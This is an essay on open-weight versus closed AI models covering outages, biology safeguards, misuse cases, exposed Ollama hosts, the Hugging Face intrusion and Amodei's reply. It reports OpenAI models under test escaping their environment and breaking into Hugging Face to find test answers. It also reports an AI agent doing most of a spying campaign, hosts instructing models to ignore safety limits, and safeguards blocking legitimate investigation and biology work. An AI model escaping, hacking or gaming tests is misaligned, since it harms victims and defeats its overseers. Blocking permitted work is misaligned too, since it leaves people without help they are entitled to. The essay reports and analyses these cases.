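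The response left users without the model for nearly three weeks. Those affected included Americans whom the order didn't target and defenders who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. When Fable 5 came back, its new classifier interrupted harmless programming and debugging more often and passed those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

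The biology safeguards were stricter still. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An update on 7 August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Anthropic said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research because it continued to block virology, toxicology and molecule design.

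These interruptions would not have affected someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June (CAISI, 2026), while Fable 5 was offline, and no government order could have withdrawn it from people who already had it. Being unable to withdraw a model is a serious drawback if the model is dangerous, but it is valuable to a business that has to keep working. The episode somewhat supports the letter's warning about single points of failure.

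### Evidence of criminal use

The best-documented cases of AI misuse involve closed models. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* describes a September 2025 spying campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work without direct human control. A few of the intrusions reportedly succeeded.

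Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five involved biological research that might have helped someone develop weapons, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts. It said the users were working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. In these cases a host noticed risky work, which is weaker evidence than a foiled attack.

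Anthropic could describe these cases because it can search its own traffic, but no one can search the private use of a downloaded model. A count of known incidents will therefore make closed models look worse even if open ones are misused more, so these cases do not show that criminals prefer closed models. Anthropic (2026) also reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June, but that total covers every kind of rule-breaking, and a banned user can switch to an open model.

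Until recently, attackers had good reasons to use closed models. In the 2024 exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade said most known attacks using language models had relied on GPT-4, because attackers generally want the best model. He thought Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open model that some would prefer. Joshua Saxe, who had defended Meta's security tests in the same exchange, sounded much more worried two years later. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that the risk of exposing their methods and targets to a host had discouraged attackers from using the best hosted models, and that GLM-5.2 offered them similar abilities without a host watching.

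This argument about incentives is plausible, but confirmed cases are still scarce. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model take actions. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the finding doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

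### Exposed models

The largest study of open models in use, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), measured how many people leave them accessible to strangers. Researchers from the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting makes it reachable from anywhere.

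Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries. The host count somewhat overstates how many were available at any moment, because about 36% appeared only once. About 13%, or roughly 23,000 hosts, produced nearly 76% of the observations.

Anyone who finds such a host may be able to use its model for free. A spammer could have it write phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity, with no company looking for abuse. More than 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or connect to other services. A stranger might then be able to do more than generate text, such as read private files through the model. For up to 19% of the hosts, the researchers couldn't classify the kind of network involved, which makes it harder to find and warn the person responsible.

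At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The researchers could see only the instructions that hosts revealed, and an abliterated model needs no such instructions, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of the models would refuse a harmful request.

The study shows careless deployment on a large scale and an opportunity for criminals, but not how many criminals took it. The results count against the idea that open models are automatically safer when well-meaning people run them, because most of these owners probably never intended to offer strangers a free service. They would have avoided that mistake by using a hosted model. The researchers don't consider open weights inherently bad, and they recommend the same protections as for any other computer on the internet, such as requiring a password.

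### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest example of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, which investigated an attack on its own systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent that stole credentials and moved through several groups of the company's servers over a weekend. The security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

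Hugging Face's team first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on its systems.

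Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder had been a group of its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. An open model therefore helped to investigate an incident that closed models had caused. The attack fits the letter's claim that closed systems can fail, although both companies detected this failure.

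The case has limits as evidence. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, though it says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted ones. Companies with closed models can also solve the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access afterwards, which was too late to help during the first hours of the attack. Some companies may also never be willing to send another firm a file containing their passwords. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. That is sensible for a company with the hardware and staff, but a small business would probably have to hire someone else to do it.

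### Amodei's response

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

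Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. But he disputed two security claims, that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He proposed mandatory testing, rather than a ban, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

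Critics saw a commercial motive. The Next Web quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who said open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". They do, and most of the people on the other side have money at stake too, so the motives partly cancel out. A more practical weakness of Amodei's proposal is that it relies on tests before release to decide whether an open model is too risky, and such tests can't set an upper limit on what people will later do with the weights.

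### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Amodei used biology as his example of a field where attackers have the advantage, while the letter's main example of defence was cybersecurity. The two fields differ mainly in what a defender can do with a good model.

In cybersecurity, both sides look for the same flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, an attacker finds a share *a* of them, and defenders patch a share *d* before the attacker can use them. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with about

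usable flaws = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

If a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker finds 5% of them while the defenders patch 60%, the attacker can use 100 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2. If both sides then get a better model, and the attacker finds 20% while the defenders patch 95%, the attacker can use only one, despite finding four times as many. But if the defenders are slow to install updates and patch only 80%, the attacker can use four. These figures are invented, but they show why the speed of patching matters as much as access to the model. Zuckerberg's point about computing power is strongest here, because a large software company can search its own code much more thoroughly than most attackers can.

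Developers can help defenders by giving them access to a model before its open release. Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Axios. In Z.ai's tests, the model scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, but lower than both at exploiting them. The head start was short. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article from MIT Technology Review, reports that by late September Anthropic was warning of a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download GLM-5.3. A few weeks may be enough to patch a web browser that updates itself, but not a power station's control system.

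A model can't protect people from a virus by writing a patch. Amodei fears that future models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. In the formula, better models could raise *a* within days of a release, while *d* would depend on clinical trials, factories and the public's willingness to be vaccinated.

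This asymmetry is a prediction, and an attacker would still need laboratory skills that a model may not be able to teach. Open models could also help with vaccine research and with detecting outbreaks. But these benefits mostly depend on laboratories and public health agencies, which a developer can identify and approve for access. Anthropic already runs a programme that gives verified life scientists less restricted versions of some Claude models. Wide access adds less to this kind of defence than to cybersecurity, where millions of organisations have their own systems to protect.

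Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it blocked many biology questions. If a developer published the weights of a model with the same knowledge, users could remove its refusals and would face no classifier. A developer that wants to release such a model could instead filter the dangerous biology out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did on a small scale. The filtered model could still be useful to most businesses and network defenders, but virologists would need a different one.
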